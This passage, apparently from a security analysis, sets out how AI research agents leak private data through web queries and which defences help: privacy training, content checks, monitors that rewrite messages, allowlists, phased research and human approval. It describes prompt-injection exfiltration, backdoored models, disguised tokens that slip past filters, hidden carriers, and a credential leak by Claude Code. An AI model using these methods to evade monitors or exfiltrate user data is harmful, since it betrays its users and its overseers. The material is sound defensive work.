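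To score leakage, the researchers gave a language model only the agent's web searches, in order. They had the model try to answer specific questions about the company's private documents and to state facts about them without being given a question. A separate call to the same model compared the results with a list of private facts. A task counted as leaking if any answer or statement fully or partly matched a private fact. The model also guessed what the agent was researching, but those guesses did not count towards the main figure.

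The researchers then trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. They rewarded both for doing the research well and also penalised one for searches that leaked data, a method they call Privacy-Aware Deep Research.

| Version of the agent | Tasks with every answer correct | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for task success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% |
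| Trained with the privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Privacy penalty, plus a written warning about leaks | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Privacy penalty, plus a filter that removes all named entities | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Schmalbach gives 58.7% and 9.9% for the version with the privacy penalty, figures that probably come from an earlier edition of the paper.

The penalty comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that a set of searches leaks something. Each time the agent plans a batch of searches, the classifier scores the batch alone and then together with recent searches. If the batch alone scores above 0.5, the penalty is the excess. A batch that looks harmless alone is still penalised if it makes the whole set more revealing. For example, if the earlier searches score 0.6 and the new batch raises the combined score to 0.8, the penalty is 0.2. The agent receives the larger of the two penalties.

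Even a limit of four web searches per task would leave most of this leak in place, because the untrained agent leaked in a third of tasks while making only 3.8 searches per task. The privacy-trained agent searched more, at 5.1 per task, but leaked far less because it worded its searches differently. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. A written warning without the training lowered leakage only to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less.

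The percentages depend on how capable the observer is. On 100 of the test tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's tasks, about twice as many as the original observer. Both observers ranked the three versions in the same order. The researchers designed the tasks to invite leaks, so ordinary work may leak less. The tasks also used invented documents from only three companies.

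Privacy training changes how an uncompromised agent words its searches, but it can't stop a compromised one from leaking data. An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model can train it to put private details in its searches, and one who injects an instruction can tell the agent to include the company's name. A name filter at the gateway applies in both cases, although it will miss a disguised name.

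### Checking the content of queries

A content check can stop a known secret that fits in one query, which no volume limit can do. *The Framing Gap* tested such a check with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using hidden instructions that presented a secret token as a required part of a request. The first version of the check looked for the token's exact text. When the instructions also asked for the token in a disguised form, the agent leaked it in 56.7% of trials without the check and 50.0% with it.

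The second version of the check undid the researchers' disguises before looking for the token, and it stopped all of them. The researchers then tried three disguises that this version had not been built for. GPT-4o reliably produced one of these, a simple letter substitution, and it got past the check every time. The other two produced no leaks even without a check.

The same problem appeared when the researchers put the protection into the agent's instructions. A rule against sending the token "in any form" stopped every leak, but a rule that listed particular ways of sending it let 48.8% through. A separate model that screened incoming pages flagged all 80 hostile pages and no harmless ones, but its instructions described this kind of attack, so the researchers treat that result as an upper limit.

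The tests covered one action at a time, and the researchers leave open what happens when an agent splits a secret over several calls. The small agent in *Silent Egress* often tried this when a web page contained instructions to do so. Checking all of a task's queries together would be more likely to catch a split secret, and a request limit leaves fewer queries to check. But a content check can only catch what it is designed to look for. It can detect a key or a customer number more easily than a paraphrased merger plan, and it can't detect information leaked through the agent's choice of which page to open.

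### Removing hidden carriers

Metere instead uses a monitor that rewrites outgoing messages, so that a hidden message does not survive even if nobody detects it. The monitor removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts data fields in a standard order. At stricter settings, it also standardises spacing, punctuation and the choice between synonyms, or has a language model rephrase the whole text. All this lowers the leakage bound by reducing the number of different requests the agent can send.

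Metere tested the monitor by hiding random bits in messages and measuring how much a receiver who knew the code could still recover. At the default settings, the monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels by a reported average of 60.2%, though the nine results listed for those settings average about 56%. It completely closed five of the nine channels, including invisible characters and field order. It left the other four, including spacing and synonyms, fully open, but flagged every message that used them. With every measure switched on, it reduced capacity by 100%.

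That 100% applies only to the codes Metere wrote, and *The Framing Gap* shows that a defence can catch every disguise its designers expected and still miss one they didn't. Metere's company develops the monitor. The default settings leave channels open because the stricter measures can damage legitimate text, such as computer code or tables. Research queries contain less formatting than most messages, so a gateway could probably use the strict settings more readily on queries than on email.

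The timing tests are relevant to the time windows in *AgenticOS*. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant pace closed it. An agent that paused for longer than the usual interval would still leave a visible gap unless the gateway filled it with dummy messages.

The monitor also keeps a budget of suspected hidden bits for each destination and delays or blocks messages once the budget runs out. The budget refills over time, so, like a token bucket, it can't stop an agent that sends hidden bits slowly enough. A plainly stated fact is even harder to stop, because rephrasing the message doesn't remove it.

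### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations stops a query from going directly to an attacker's server, whatever the query contains. In *The Framing Gap*, such a list blocked every attack because the token could go only to one trusted address. It would also block a secret sent in pieces to any other address. However, the agent can't contact useful sites that nobody has approved. A firm can approve a few dozen suppliers' websites, but a list works much less well for open-ended research.

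Even a strict allowlist can let data out through a permitted service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and someone showed that a malicious file could make it upload the user's documents to an attacker's account there. The gateway allowed the upload because the address was approved.

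Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the user's own session credentials. The company now treats an entry on the list as permission to use everything the site offers, including uploads. For research queries, a firm could permit reading pages on an approved site but not posting, uploading or logging in. Size caps also help, because a cap just large enough for a question is too small for most documents.

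A list of approved destinations does little to stop queries made in good faith that together leak data, because the search engine that receives them is on the list. The agent can also still signal through its choice of approved pages, but only to someone who can see which pages it chooses.

### Research before private data

An agent can't leak data it hasn't read. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) applies this to an agent that repairs software faults. The agent can search the web freely at first, but the system removes its web access as soon as it requests the company's live data. Its earlier queries can't contain that data, however many it sends or how long they are.

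Hostile instructions from a web page may still be in the agent's memory when the second phase begins. They can mislead the agent or make it misuse its tools, but it can no longer send anything out through a web query. The system should also start each research phase with an empty memory, or the agent could bring in private data from an earlier task.

*The Framing Gap* offers some evidence for a related design, in which one model holds the secret and chooses the actions while another reads the web page. No attack succeeded, and the system summarised nine of ten harmless pages adequately. The researchers note that this was an easy case because the plan did not depend on what the page contained.

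Of the 1,001 research tasks that Gurung and colleagues built, 790 combine private documents with web pages, and in many of these the agent can't word its next search until it has read a private document. If an agent needs to search again after opening private data, Duffield would have a person review what it has read and approve the return to the research phase.

The original request can also be confidential. An employee can remove a customer's name from a fault report, but a board member asking about a company the firm may buy has to name it. The websites the agent visits would then reveal which company it is, even though the agent had opened no files.

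### Human approval

A person reviewing queries can notice a project name or see that a query has nothing to do with the task, but approval fails when there are too many requests to review. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic reports that approval fatigue set in within weeks, and it responded by confining the agent to a sandbox, which cut permission requests by 84%.

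If every query needed approval, the gear agent's firm, which runs 100 tasks a day with 20 queries each, would have to approve 2,000 queries a day. Its employees would soon stop reading them. They would also see one query at a time, which makes it hard to notice a fact spread over several. Approval is more useful at a few important moments, such as before an agent exceeds its request limit, contacts a new destination or returns to the web after reading private data.

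Approval also fails when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was no obvious reason for the model to refuse or the user to object. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment would work in such a case, including limiting where the agent can send data and keeping the credentials out of its reach.

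### Matching leaks to defences

For most leaks, a firm needs both a limit and another defence:

| Leak | Limit that reduces it | Defence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Short secret in one query | None that still permits free-text questions | Keep the secret out of the agent's reach, or finish the research before opening it |
| Large file over many queries | Request limit and query size cap, with totals across tasks | Destination list |
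| Known secret sent in pieces | Request limit | Destination list, and content checks that cover the whole task |
| Data hidden in characters, spacing or wording | Query size cap | Monitor that rewrites queries, or fixed forms |
| Repeated queries used as a signal | Caching window | Cached-only access |
| Timing of requests | Request limit | Release at a constant pace, with dummy messages in the gaps |
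| Choice of links on an attacker's site | Request limit, only slightly | Download all links and choose locally, or cached-only access |
| Domains visible to a network observer | Request limit, only slightly | VPN, fewer websites, or decoys chosen by the gateway |
| Honest queries that add up | Request limit, only slightly | Privacy training, removal of names, and review of the whole list of queries |
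| Upload through an approved service | Query size cap | Permit only reading, and check whose account receives the data |
| Private facts in a model's answers to outsiders | Answer size cap and a request limit for each caller | Fixed answer formats, and no access to data the caller may not see |
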